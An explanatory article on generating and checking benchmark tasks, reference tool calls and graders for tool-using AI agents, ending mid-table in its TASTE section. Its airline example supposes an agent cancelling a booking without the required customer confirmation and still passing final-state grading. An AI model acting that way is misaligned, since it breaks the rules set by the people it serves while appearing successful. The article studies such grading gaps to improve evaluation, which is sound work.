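# Generating and checking tasks and reference tool calls for evaluating AI agents

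## What is in an agent test, and why generate it automatically?

An AI agent is a language model that can use software to act, for example by searching a database, sending an email, booking a flight or running code. Developers test agents on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a way to decide whether each attempt succeeded. Writing these tasks by hand is slow, so language models increasingly write the tasks, work out the correct answers and grade the attempts, and people check some of the result. The same steps can produce exercises for training agents. A bad task matters more in a test, where it makes the agent's score wrong, than in training, where it is one weak example among thousands.

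### How a language model calls a tool

A language model produces text, so it cannot cancel a booking on its own. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the arrangement as a contract between the model and an application. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools. The model replies with ordinary prose or with a tool call, a request to run a named function with given arguments. In Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, such a request has an identifier, the tool's name and an object holding the arguments. The application runs the function and sends back the result, the model reads it, and the loop repeats until the model stops asking for tools. The model never sees the code behind a tool. It has only the results and a description of the tool, the tool schema, which might look like this:

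```json
{
  "name": "cancel_reservation",
  "description": "Cancel one reservation and return its record.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "id": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["id"]
  }
}
```

A program can check any call against the schema, but this only catches malformed calls, not well-formed calls that are mistaken. The program would reject `cancel_reservation(id=7)` because 7 is a number and the schema requires a string. It would accept `cancel_reservation(id="Z9")` even if no booking Z9 exists.

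The field names above come from the specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard through which agents find and call tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools. On request, it lists their schemas or runs one of them. According to the July release post from Model Context Protocol (2026), its main developer kits get close to half a billion downloads a month. MCP is useful for generating tests because a pipeline can fetch the schemas of a real service exactly as an agent would.

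### The parts of a task, and a toy example

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a task as a user's request, a starting state of the environment, a set of available tools and an expected outcome. A grader, which may be a program, a language model or both, then marks the agent's attempt as pass or fail. A small airline task has all of these parts.

Dana Reyes, customer u7, wants to cancel her trip to Denver and to know what her other two trips cost together. The airline's records start like this:

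| Booking | Customer | Destination | Price | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | u7 | Denver | $210 | active |
| B2 | u7 | Chicago | $140 | active |
| C3 | u7 | Miami | $185 | active |

The agent has three tools. `find_reservations(user_id)` returns a customer's booking numbers, `get_reservation(id)` returns one record, and `cancel_reservation(id)` changes a booking's status to cancelled. The airline's only rule is that the agent must ask the customer to confirm before it cancels anything.

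The reference answer consists of one reference call, `cancel_reservation(id="A1")`, and one figure that the agent must report, 325. The grader is a program that checks each part. It compares the database records at the end of the run with those the reference call would have produced, which is called final-state grading, and it searches the agent's messages for "325". Final-state grading alone would not check whether the agent told Dana the sum, because telling her changes nothing in the database. This layout follows *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the model for many later benchmarks of this kind.

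A correct run could contain these calls:

| Step | Tool call | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `find_reservations(user_id="u7")` | A1, B2, C3 |
| 2 | `get_reservation(id="A1")` | Denver, $210, active |
| 3 | `get_reservation(id="B2")` | Chicago, $140, active |
| 4 | `get_reservation(id="C3")` | Miami, $185, active |
| 5 | `cancel_reservation(id="A1")` | Denver, $210, cancelled |

Between steps 4 and 5, the agent asks Dana to confirm, and she does. After step 5, it tells her that the Denver trip is canceled and that the other two cost $325. The run's trajectory is the full record of its messages, calls and replies, in order. An agent that looked up C3 before B2 would produce a different trajectory but the same final records, and it would also pass.

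Steps 1 to 4 are read calls, which only fetch information. Step 5 is a write call, which changes the environment. The airline part of τ-bench has six write tools and seven others, working on a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. In MCP, a server can mark a tool as read-only with a field called `readOnlyHint`, and a tool without the mark is assumed to be one that may change the environment. A March post from Model Context Protocol (2026) warns that the mark is only a hint, because a server can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files. A pipeline can identify write calls more reliably by running each call and comparing the records before and after.

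In a conversational test, a second language model plays Dana. This simulated user follows a private instruction that describes her identity, her wishes and perhaps her mood. Yao and colleagues' simulated user sees the conversation but, like a real customer, does not see the agent's tool calls. *T1-Bench* (2026) also pairs the agent with a simulated customer, so no person has to take part while the test runs. The private instruction must lead to only one outcome. If Dana had two trips to Denver and the instruction did not specify which to cancel, the simulated user might choose A1 in one run and the other trip in the next. A grader that expected A1 would then fail an agent that correctly cancelled the other trip. To find such gaps, Yao and colleagues ran each of their retail tasks more than 40 times and inspected those with few or no successes.

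### Repeated runs

Even a well-specified task can pass on one run and fail on the next, because the agent and the simulated user both choose their words partly at random. Yao and colleagues proposed a measure of consistency for this, pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts at a task succeed. The older measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of them does. If c of n recorded runs passed, the estimate of pass^k for that task is

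C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. Suppose an agent passes the airline task in three runs out of four. Of the six possible pairs of runs, three avoid the failed one, so pass^2 is 0.5. By the same count pass^3 is 0.25 and pass^4 is zero. Pass@2, meanwhile, is 1, because every pair contains a success.

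Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calculates that an agent with a 75% chance of passing a task on each run has about a 42% chance of passing all three runs. Applying the same calculation to a benchmark's average success rate can be misleading. In 2024, Yao and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o passed about 61% of retail tasks on a single run and about 25% on all eight runs. If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, the second figure would have been about 2%. The agent must have been nearly certain to pass some tasks and unlikely to pass others, which the single-run average doesn't show.

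### Counting a grader's mistakes

All these scores assume that the grader is right, but it can make two kinds of error. One is a false rejection, where the grader fails a successful run. For example, an agent writes "three hundred and twenty-five dollars" and the search for "325" finds nothing. The other is a false acceptance, where a failed run passes. An agent that cancels A1 without asking Dana first breaks the airline's rule, but it leaves the same final records as a correct run. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own grader.

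To measure such mistakes, researchers have experts judge a sample of runs and treat their verdict as the truth. Suppose they do so for 100 runs:

| | Expert: succeeded | Expert: failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: pass | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Grader: fail | 12 | 38 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The false rejection rate is 12 out of 60 successful runs, or 20%. The false acceptance rate is 2 out of 40 failed runs, or 5%. Precision is the share of the grader's passes that were successful runs, 48 out of 50, or 96%. Recall is the share of successful runs that the grader passed, 48 out of 60, or 80%.

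Grader and expert agree on 86 runs, but some of that agreement would arise by luck. A grader that handed out its 50 passes at random would, on average, match the expert on 30 successes and 20 failures, half of all runs. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

κ = (0.86 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.72.

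A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when nearly all runs have the same outcome. If 90 out of 100 runs succeed, a grader that passes every run agrees with the expert 90% of the time but has a kappa of 0.

Precision also depends on the agent under test. Suppose the same grader, which fails 20% of successful runs and passes 5% of failed ones, checks 1,000 runs by a weak agent that succeeds in only 100. It passes 80 of the successes and 45 of the 900 failures, so its precision is 64%, down from 96% for the stronger agent in the table. The weak agent scores 12.5% when its true success rate is 10%, and the stronger agent scores 50% when its true rate is 60%, so the measured gap between them is smaller than the real one.

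### Why people want to automate

The toy task took a few paragraphs to write. For a realistic task, an author has to write the instructions, configure the environment, derive the correct sequence of tool calls and verify that an agent can reach the target state (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026, *A Matter of TASTE*). *MCPMark* (2025) reports that each task took three to five hours of focused expert effort, even though one AI agent helped to create the tasks and another helped the experts complete them. That is about 380 to 635 hours for its 127 tasks. For *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), Li, Zhao and colleagues spent several weeks checking and refining candidate tasks before implementing them. They ended up with 108 tasks, each with its own handmade grading script.

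Such costs kept the earlier, carefully graded MCP benchmarks below 250 tasks, as *MCP-Atlas* (2026) points out, and small benchmarks give imprecise scores. If an agent passes half of 108 tasks, its score has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. With 676 tasks, the size of the automatically generated benchmark MCPEval, the margin is under four. A larger sample reduces sampling error but doesn't fix defective tasks, and *MCP-Atlas* cautions that automatic generation can compromise quality and naturalness.

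The other reason to generate tests automatically is that fixed tests become less useful over time. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are near the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. They divide the gap between the first and fifth models' scores by its standard error to get R, then compute exp(−R²), which is 1 when the two models tie. By this index, 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks were highly or very highly saturated. That count depends heavily on how the index adjusts for test size. It treats a benchmark of n items as if it had only √n, so that very large test sets don't dominate. When the researchers removed this adjustment, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands. The ranking from least to most saturated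 hardly changed, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact count.

Benchmarks can saturate quickly. Anthropic reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair faults in real software projects, rose from 40% to over 80% in one year. The pace looks similar in robotics, where *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026) found that manipulation benchmarks that were hard at release had saturated 7 to 21 months later.

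It is doubtful that generated tasks would take longer to saturate. Akhtar and colleagues found that expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of comparable age, and that keeping the test data private made no clear difference. Fully synthetic benchmarks showed little saturation, but they were too new for this to be strong evidence. The better argument for automation is that it can make old tasks easier to replace, so that how soon they saturate matters less. Regular refreshing is one of the remedies that Akhtar and colleagues recommend.

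### Where errors enter

A generated test can have errors in the task, the reference or the grader. A task is valid if its request can be fulfilled in its environment and its reference answer is correct for that request.

The error in the second Denver trip was in the task, because the request did not determine what the agent should do. Anthropic describes a real case from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. If a task asks for a script without specifying where to save it, but the tests check only one place, an agent that saves a correct script elsewhere will fail.

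The reference would be wrong if it stored a total of 535, the price of all three bookings, when Dana asked about only two. A reference can also be too narrow. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline policy of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and got the customer a better result than the task's author had foreseen, but the benchmark counted this as a failure.

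A grader can be wrong even when the task and reference are sound. On CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, one grader rejected "96.12" because it required "96.124991…". Opus 4.5's score on the test rose from 42% to 95% after Anthropic fixed the grading, fixed some ambiguous tasks, and ran the model in less restrictive software, so the grading fixes explain only part of the increase.

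*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses two conditions instead of three locations. Task validity requires that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability under test, and outcome validity requires that a positive grade indicates success. The paper places checks on the reference answer under task validity. For generated tests, it helps to treat the reference separately, because a pipeline often produces it in a separate step and because extra runs cannot average out its errors. A wrong stored total of 535, for example, fails every agent that adds correctly, on every run. Anthropic accordingly treats a strong model's 0% pass rate over many attempts as a probable sign of a broken task. A task that wrongly passes every agent gives no such signal, because its results look the same as those of an easy task.

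## How does a model write a request first and work out the tool calls afterwards?

The most direct way to automate the writing of a task like Dana's is to follow the order a person would. A language model writes the request, a capable agent attempts it with the real tools, and if the attempt succeeds, its tool calls become the reference calls. In *MCPEval*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) built a full pipeline of this kind at Salesforce. They meant it for testing but also suggest using the recorded runs to train agents.

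### From tool schemas to reference calls

The pipeline fetches the tool schemas from an MCP server and puts them into a prompt, which a model uses to write a task. The request has to contain every detail that the tools need, since the agent cannot guess a customer number. Liu and colleagues noticed that first drafts could omit such details. For the airline server, a draft might say only "Cancel my trip to Denver", which doesn't include the `user_id` that the agent needs to call `find_reservations`.

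A strong agent then tries to carry out the draft request on the live server. If it fails, it sends the task back to the model, which might add "I am customer u7" before the agent tries again. If it succeeds, the pipeline stores the request with the agent's calls. The software documentation for Salesforce AI Research's *MCPEval* also recommends having a model read the recorded run and rewrite the request to describe that run more exactly. For example, "my trips" could become "my three active trips" if the agent looked those up.

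To test another agent, a program compares its calls with the stored ones. Strict matching passes a run only if the tool names, the argument values and the order are all the same as in the reference. Flexible matching gives partial credit. It accepts an argument whose similarity to the stored value is at least 0.6, and an order whose similarity is at least 0.5, where 1 means identical. The overall score is a weighted sum, by default

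0.4 × names + 0.4 × arguments + 0.2 × order.

Suppose the reference for Dana's task is the five-call run from the airline example. An agent that looks up C3 before B2 fails strict matching but can still pass under flexible matching. If the server also had a tool `list_trips(user_id)` that returned all of a customer's bookings and prices at once, an agent could complete the task correctly in two calls by using it and then cancelling A1. Only one of those calls appears in the reference, so this agent would score badly under either method.

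### The 2025 experiment

Liu and colleagues tried the pipeline on 676 tasks in five domains: healthcare, Airbnb listings, sports, US national parks and Yahoo Finance. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 supplied the reference calls, and ten other models took the test. A model judge also scored each result on whether it covered the request and was accurate, complete and useful. All ten models are now long out of date, so the results are of interest only for what they reveal about the method. Three of the models illustrate it best:

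| Average score | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict matching | 80.2% | 79.4% | 65.2% |
| Flexible matching | 84.3% | 83.6% | 71.8% |
| Tool names | 79.3% | 76.8% | 58.8% |
| Arguments | 87.6% | 87.8% | 80.3% |
| Order | 87.3% | 88.7% | 80.3% |
| Judged completion | 80.7% | 78.5% | 94.9% |

OpenAI's o3 scored 15 points lower than GPT-4o on strict matching but 14 points higher on judged completion. On the national parks tasks, o3 scored 44% on strict matching and about 91% on completion. Flexible matching narrowed the strict-matching gap only to 12.5 points. With the default weights, about two-thirds of the remaining gap comes from tool names. o3 mostly differed from the reference in its choice of tools, and leniency about arguments and order does not help with that.

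Tools that differ from GPT-4.1's choices are not necessarily worse. Liu and colleagues concluded that the matching scores measured how closely a model followed GPT-4.1's way of working, not the quality of its tool calls. GPT-4.1-mini had the highest scores for arguments and order, and they guessed that OpenAI had trained it to imitate GPT-4.1.

The bias arises because many requests have several correct solutions, but a single run records only one, and the reference model's tendencies determine which. An agent with similar tendencies will match the record more often than an equally competent agent with different ones. Adding tasks does not average out the bias, because the reference model has the same tendencies on each new task.

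It is unclear how much of o3's deficit came from this bias. Another language model assigned the completion scores, and its judgment is not a check against the facts. Across models and domains, the matching and completion scores had a correlation of only 0.43, so at least one of them is a poor guide to success. A direct test would be to have o3 record a second set of reference calls and see whether the gap reversed.

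Two studies make the bias plausible, though neither covers tool calls. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied models that both wrote and graded tests, mainly in translation. Each model ranked itself first. Writing the test and grading it each contributed to the bias, and doing both produced more bias than either alone. Instructing the models to write more varied texts did not remove it. *Silencer* (2025) found that models generally did better on benchmarks they had generated themselves.

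*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for agents, using tasks written by several families of models. On average, a model scored only half a point higher on tasks from its own family, but some exceptions were large. GLM-5.1 scored 71.9% on its own family's tasks and 46.4% on the rest, though part of that gap could be because its family wrote easier tasks. When the researchers removed each model's own-family tasks, GLM-5.1 fell from second place to third and the ranking otherwise barely changed. Having several model families write the tasks therefore seems to protect a ranking fairly well, but it does less for any single task, because the reference tool calls for that task still come from one run.

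### When a completed run is wrong

The verification step in MCPEval can also accept a wrong call as the reference, even if every agent has the same habits. Suppose the reference agent misreads Dana's request and calls `cancel_reservation(id="B2")`. The server cancels the Chicago trip and returns a normal record. Unless the agent notices its mistake, nothing triggers a rewrite, and the wrong call becomes the reference. Every agent that correctly cancels the Denver trip will then fail.

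Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic verification can produce false references, especially for ambiguous or open-ended tasks. The optional rewriting step might repair this one, since a model that reads the run may notice the Chicago booking and change the request to match. But it may instead tidy the wording and leave the mistake in place.

The pipeline verifies tasks with a single agent and rewrites any task the agent cannot complete until it can. Some of those tasks were impossible as first written, but others may only have been too hard for that agent. The resulting test is likely to contain few tasks beyond the reference model's ability, which makes it less useful for measuring stronger models.

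A run that counts as successful can still produce a wrong answer. Kamiński and colleagues also start with a written goal, which an agent pursues on live MCP servers, and they take reference answers only from runs that their pipeline counts as successes. Human annotators reviewed 750 of the resulting tasks and judged 99% of the questions valid but only 79% of the reference answers fully correct.

For this reason, Kamiński and colleagues do not grade the final answer. Instead, a model reduces each successful run to a list of required effects, for example that a certain value must appear in a tool's reply. A program then checks the list against the original run and discards the task if any effect is missing, which removes about a quarter of the tasks. The check catches requirements that the model made up, but it does not show whether the original run did what the user wanted. The method also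 reduces the advantage of resembling the reference model, but does not eliminate it. A requirement to use a tool can list several interchangeable tools, but only 15.5% of these requirements do.

Even a correct reference can go out of date on a live server. Kamiński and colleagues repeated 246 recorded runs and found that only 33% of the completed calls gave the same result as before. Nearly all the others still worked but returned something different. Developer tools were the most stable, with 90% of results matching, while searches of scholarly and government sources matched only 19% to 25% of the time. A changed result, such as a new stock price, doesn't affect grading that compares only calls, unless a later call depends on that result. For example, if the task is to look up the cheapest listing and then fetch its details, the stored argument could point to a listing that is no longer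 the cheapest. Kamiński and colleagues avoid this problem by testing agents on recorded replies, but an agent then gets an error if it makes a reasonable call that the reference run never made.

*HERA* (2026), a paper about getting agents to decline tasks they cannot do, has a better safeguard against wrong runs. A model writes the rules for checking a task before any agent attempts it. A separate agent then solves the task using only the information a tested agent would have, and the pipeline replays its run from the starting state. The pipeline also tests the rules on wrong and incomplete outcomes, which they should reject. In Dana's case, the rules might require that A1 is cancelled and the other two bookings stay active. The run that cancelled B2 would fail this check and would not become a reference. A successful run shows only that the task is possible, while the rules define what counts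 as correct. The rules can still be wrong if the model that wrote them misunderstood the task.

### Planning the answer along with the request

A model can plan a solution when it writes the task, instead of waiting for an agent to find one. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, used this approach to test how agents cope with difficult users, such as those who make vague requests or change their minds. Their benchmark has 1,638 test samples in 59 environments, which a language model also built. The model starts from real user queries, specifies the records, the tools and the conditions for using each tool, and then turns the specification into a Python program.

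For each starting state of an environment, the model writes a task. It then lists the shortest sequence of calls that should complete the task, the changes those calls should make to the records, and the conditions that must hold at the end. It also notes which actions must come before others. A program runs the planned calls and checks that they have the expected effects. If they don't, the model revises the task. APIGen-MT, a pipeline for making training data, also runs its planned calls as one of its checks.

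The pipeline's last step is to produce the user's messages. It divides the planned calls into segments, and a model writes one message for each segment without mentioning tool names or internal identifiers. For Dana's task, the calls that look up her bookings might become "What trips do I have coming up?" and the last call might become "Please cancel the one to Denver." A model then rewrites some of these cooperative conversations to make the user vague, contradictory or hostile.

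Running the plan guarantees that the reference calls work and lead to the expected records. This is a stronger check than an ordinary completed run, because the pipeline has a separate statement of what should change. But the plan and that statement both depend on the same model's interpretation of the task. Suppose the task is to cancel Dana's cheapest trip, which is B2 at $140, but the model plans to cancel A1. It would probably also write that A1 should end up cancelled, so the plan would pass the replay. Yang and colleagues have another model check that the user's messages agree with the task, which may catch such a mistake but cannot rule it out.

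The replay also does not prove that the plan is the shortest one or the only good one. To pass, an agent must perform all the essential actions in the plan, so it could fail for finding a shortcut. All 19 models that Yang and colleagues tested succeeded on fewer than 40% of the samples. Difficult users explain part of this, since nearly all the models did worse with them than with cooperative ones. It is unclear from the scores alone how many of the failures are due to faulty or overly narrow references.

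*Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) applies joint generation to 16,665 professional tasks that end in a deliverable such as a file. A model writes each task's instruction and hidden solution plan from the same description of a workspace. Replaying tool calls would be less useful for checking these tasks, because two good reports can differ in almost every sentence. Programs check some of the criteria, and a model judge scores the open-ended ones.

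*ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) does without a reference solution. A developer describes the wanted tasks in plain language, for example ten email tasks of medium difficulty, and a model writes the tasks, the data and the scoring rules, which can be used for testing or training. The pipeline checks that every action in the description corresponds to a tool and that the scoring covers it. It uses a single call to a language model to decide whether a task is solvable. Producing 1,040 environments cost $80, or about eight cents each. But no agent has to complete a task before it enters the benchmark, so the developer has only a language model's judgment that the task can be done.

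### Starting from specifications, logs or documents

The methods above that record or replay a run need working tools, but developers may want to test an agent on a private or unfinished service that they cannot safely run. *Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026) describes a pipeline built at Apple that needs only the tool specifications. A model first expands each tool's description, then writes a scenario with a request and an ordered list of expected calls. It invents a reply for each call and, if the scenario is long enough, splits the scenario into a conversation. During a test, the agent receives the invented replies, and the expected calls serve as the reference.

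The specifications guarantee little more than the form of the reference calls. A model could write `cancel_reservation(id="DENVER-01")`, which fits the airline's schema, and invent a reply that confirms the cancellation. The scenario would be internally consistent, but the real server would reject the call. The scenario also has no prepared reply for an agent that makes sensible calls outside the expected list.

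Karumuri and colleagues used only model judges to assess the scenarios from seven MCP specifications. The average score for tool calling was 0.91 out of 1, and a judge from another company gave nearly the same average, but only 32% of the records got a perfect score. The most common fault by far was a wrong argument value, which is also the fault a schema is least able to prevent. Quality was lowest for Git, the version-control system, where each tool has 11 parameters on average. Such scenarios could be useful for a first trial of an agent, but before using them to decide which of two agents is better, somebody should run the reference calls on the real service.

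Deployment logs, by contrast, have the advantage of recording situations that really happened. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses about 250,000 logged sessions of coding and general-purpose agents to build tests for particular kinds of bad behaviour. A developer describes the behaviour, for example retrying a failed job without reading the error log. A program searches the sessions for likely cases, and a small language model confirms them. The pipeline then cuts each session just before the bad decision and gives the model under test everything up to that point. The model then produces the next turn.

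This can test behaviour that the final-state grader in the airline example misses. If a logged agent had cancelled A1 without asking Dana, the pipeline could cut the session just before the cancellation and check whether another model asks her first. There are no reference calls. Three model judges score the next turn from 0 to 5 using a rubric for that behaviour, and the model passes if the average is at least 4.

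The context is realistic because it comes from a log, but the pipeline may identify the logged behaviour incorrectly. In a sample of 100 cases, both human annotators confirmed the behaviour in 84%. A good next turn also does not show that the agent would complete the task, because the pipeline never executes it. The nine models that Min and colleagues tested passed only 27% of cases on average. Every case comes from a point where an earlier agent had already gone wrong, so this figure does not show how often the models would behave badly in ordinary situations.

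A company's own documents can also define a test, if they come with examples of finished work. Saxena, Maurya and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Benchmark Generation for Evaluating Enterprise-scale LLM Agents*, studied agents that move Microsoft's services to a new platform. Developers had already moved 11 services by hand, which took 20 to 25 weeks each on average. Their code changes could serve as references, but were mixed with unrelated bug fixes and new features. The pipeline separates them using the migration documents. Each document describes one small job, such as changing the format of file paths, and the pipeline selects the code changes that contain its keywords. If a document has no exact keywords, a language model writes a search pattern instead. When the requirements change, developers edit the documents and generate the benchmark again.

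The references in this case are human code edits, not tool calls, so they do not depend on a model's ability to do the migration. However, the pipeline may miss some relevant edits when it selects them. Saxena and colleagues compared the generated benchmarks for four services with versions that developers had put together by hand. Everything the pipeline selected was also in the developers' versions, but it found only 25% to 67% of what they had included. Some of these omissions may have been correct, as an early version of the developers' benchmarks contained obsolete files. But if a missing edit was necessary, an agent that made it would get a lower precision score, because the grader counts every edit without a match in the reference as a mistake.

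## How can the tool calls be chosen first and the request written to fit?

When a model writes the request first, an agent still has to find the right calls, and tasks too hard for that agent tend to drop out of the test. Some pipelines avoid this by choosing the tool calls first and then having a model write a request that those calls would fulfil. Min, Jung and colleagues (2025) argue in *GOAT* that this order is easier for a language model, because summarising finished work takes less skill than planning it. Their pipeline mostly makes training data, but with some human labelling it also produced a test.

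A calls-first pipeline can produce a request that doesn't match the fixed calls. In the request-first pipelines, the error could instead be in the stored calls, as when the reference agent cancelled Dana's Chicago trip by mistake.

### From a graph of tools to a request

Shen, Song and colleagues (2023), in *TaskBench*, built an early test of this kind. They start with a tool graph, which has a link from one tool to another if the output of the one can serve as input to the other. Suppose the airline adds a fourth tool, `get_weather(city)`. Its graph could then have these links:

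| From | To | Value passed on |
|---|---|---|
| `find_reservations` | `get_reservation` | booking number |
| `find_reservations` | `cancel_reservation` | booking number |
| `get_reservation` | `get_weather` | destination |
| `cancel_reservation` | `get_weather` | destination |

A program samples a small part of the graph, which may be a single tool, a chain or a branching structure. Suppose it draws the chain `find_reservations` → `get_reservation` → `get_weather`. A model receives these tools and links and writes a matching request, such as "I'm customer u7. What's the weather like where my first booking takes me?" It then fills in the arguments `user_id="u7"`, `id="A1"` and `city="Denver"`. A branching sample, where `find_reservations` feeds both `get_reservation` and `cancel_reservation`, might lead to the request "Cancel my Denver trip and tell me what the Miami one cost."

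Shen and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 17,331 samples in this way, with up to ten tools each. A program or a model checked that the finished calls still matched the sampled part of the graph, and human experts reviewed the requests. Experts rated the naturalness of the requests at 3.89 out of 5 when the model was given the links between tools, compared with 3.44 when it was given the same tools without the links.

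How much a graph helps depends on how selective it is. For everyday services such as web search and shopping, Shen and colleagues let any tool follow any other. Their graph of 40 tools therefore has all 1,560 (40 × 39) possible links and rules out no pairs. Linking tools by matching outputs to inputs is more selective but can still produce odd combinations. In the airline graph, `cancel_reservation` returns a destination and `get_weather` accepts one, so a program could sample that pair. The model would then have to invent a customer who cancels a trip to Denver and wants to know the weather there.

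### Testing the links by running them

None of these steps runs a tool, so a link is only a guess based on the tools' descriptions. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs*, found that such guesses are often wrong. Their pipeline, EDGE, makes training data from 2,318 tools for Korean public services, while human experts wrote the tasks in the accompanying test. A model first estimates how likely each candidate link is to work. The pipeline then calls the live services and records each link's successes and failures. It mostly follows links with good records but sometimes tries uncertain ones, and it drops a link once its estimated chance of working is too low. A value that doesn't fit counts heavily against a link, while a temporary server fault counts only slightly.

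Only 50.2% of the links the model proposed worked when called. Most of the links that the pipeline pruned were bad, with 14.8% of them working, compared with 62.7% of those it kept. More than a third of the surviving links still failed, and some of these had been tried only a few times.

Kim and colleagues also handle an ambiguity that a simple graph doesn't show. `find_reservations` returns three booking numbers for Dana, but `get_reservation` accepts only one. If there is a single value, their pipeline passes it on directly. If there are two to five, it makes a separate call for each. If there are more than five, it adds a step that selects some of them, for example the largest or those after a certain date. The model that writes the request is given this structure, so it can write "all my trips" or "my most expensive trip" instead of leaving it unclear which trips the user means.

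A successful call shows that the receiving tool accepts the value, but not that anybody would want the two calls together. For example, looking up the weather in Denver would succeed after cancelling a trip there, but a user would have little reason to ask for both.

*ToolSpace* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tries to solve this by taking the links in its graph from recorded agent runs. Fixed rules create a link if, for example, one call used a value that the previous call had returned, or both calls affected the same object. The link's weight is the share of the first call's uses that were directly followed by the second. If cancellations came right after 30 of 100 booking look-ups, that link would have a weight of 0.3. A program then walks through the graph, favouring heavier links, and runs each call, stepping back if one fails. This should make strange combinations rarer. However, one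 of the largest collections of runs used for the graph had real tools but synthetic instructions, so a common link may reflect what models were told to do more than what people need.

### Writing the request from calls that have run

In *Firefly*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a model explore real services before deciding what a task will be about. They made 5,144 tasks with 993 tools, nearly all for training, and set aside 200 as a test. In an early trial without a graph linking the tools, the model picked unrelated tools, and almost every task came out as a single look-up. In the final pipeline, the model calls a tool on a live server and then chooses its next calls from a random selection of linked tools. When the exploration ends, the model selects some of the recorded calls and writes a question that their replies can answer.

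One exploration, for example, looked up the registration records of amazon.com and netflix.com. The resulting task is to find which was registered first and by how many years. The stored answer is 1994 for Amazon, 1997 for Netflix and a difference of three years.

Lu and colleagues describe such labels as correct by construction, because they come from replies that real tools returned. Their own audit does not bear this out. Annotators judged 50 tasks that the pipeline's model judge had accepted, mixed with 50 that it had rejected, without knowing which was which:

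| Share of tasks | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Clear instructions | 84% | 64% |
| Only one defensible answer | 82% | 66% |
| Correct label | 80% | 72% |
| All three | 78% | 38% |

The 78% is based on 50 accepted tasks, so its margin of error is about 11 points, but it is clearly well below 100%. A real reply guarantees only that the raw information existed. The model still has to choose the right fields, sometimes calculate with them, as with the three-year difference, and write a question with only one answer. More than a third of the tasks the judge rejected met all the criteria. The whole dataset cost about $47,000, or $9 per accepted task.

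In *Δτ-Bench*, Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) also execute the calls, but after a model has written the request. They built simulated services in 42 domains and sampled paths through a graph of each domain's tools. A model writes a request that needs every tool on the path, and another model screens it for clarity, naturalness and a coherent purpose. The pipeline then fills in the arguments, replays the calls from the starting records and keeps the task only if every call succeeds with the intended effect. This produced 1,588 tasks, 397 of them for testing. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 running in its Codex software, succeeded on 42.3%.

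Knowing the calls in advance also makes it possible to update a test when its tools change. Qiao and colleagues made six versions of their services, in which tools are renamed, split or merged. For each version, a program finds the shortest combination of available tools that does the same work, and replays it. If the airline merged its two look-up tools into one, the reference for Dana's task would get shorter, but her request and the correct final records would stay the same.

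### How TASTE samples its sequences

The most developed calls-first method for making tests is TASTE (Task Synthesis from Tool Sequence Evolution). Keren and colleagues designed it to increase coverage, the range of tool combinations that a benchmark exercises. An author who starts from everyday scenarios may reuse the same few combinations without noticing. TASTE instead samples thousands of sequences of tool names, selects a varied subset, and then builds tasks around them.

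The sampler is a simple statistical model that chooses each tool on the basis of the two before it. It learns from the verdicts of a language model, Gemini-3-Flash, which judges whether a sequence could arise in a realistic scenario under the company's rules. Plausible sequences add to one table of counts. For implausible sequences, the judge also identifies the calls at fault, and only those add to a second table. If c stands for the two preceding tools and t for a possible next tool, the sampler computes a score from each table:

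S⁺(t | c) = (C⁺(c, t) + λ₀) / (C⁺(c) + mλ₀)

S⁻(t | c) = (C⁻(c, t) + λ₀) / (C⁻(c) + mλ₀)

C⁺(c, t) is the plausible count for t after c, C⁺(c) is the total for all tools after c, and m is the number of tools. C⁻ is the same for the implausible table. The constant λ₀, set to 0.1, keeps combinations that have not yet occurred from having a score of zero. The probability of choosing t is then proportional to

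(S⁺(t | c) / S⁻(t | c)^λ)^T.

The weight λ determines how much the implausible examples matter, and Keren and colleagues set it to 1. A larger exponent T makes the sampler favour high-scoring tools more strongly. T starts at 3 and falls towards 1 during training, and it is 1.5 when the sampler draws the final pool.

Suppose that the last two tools were `find_reservations` and `get_reservation`, and that the tables contain ten plausible and eight implausible continuations:

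| Next tool | Plausible | Implausible | S⁺ | S⁻ | S⁺/S⁻ | Chance, T = 1 | Chance, T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `cancel_reservation` | 6 | 1 | 0.587 | 0.131 | 4.48 | 62% | 72% |
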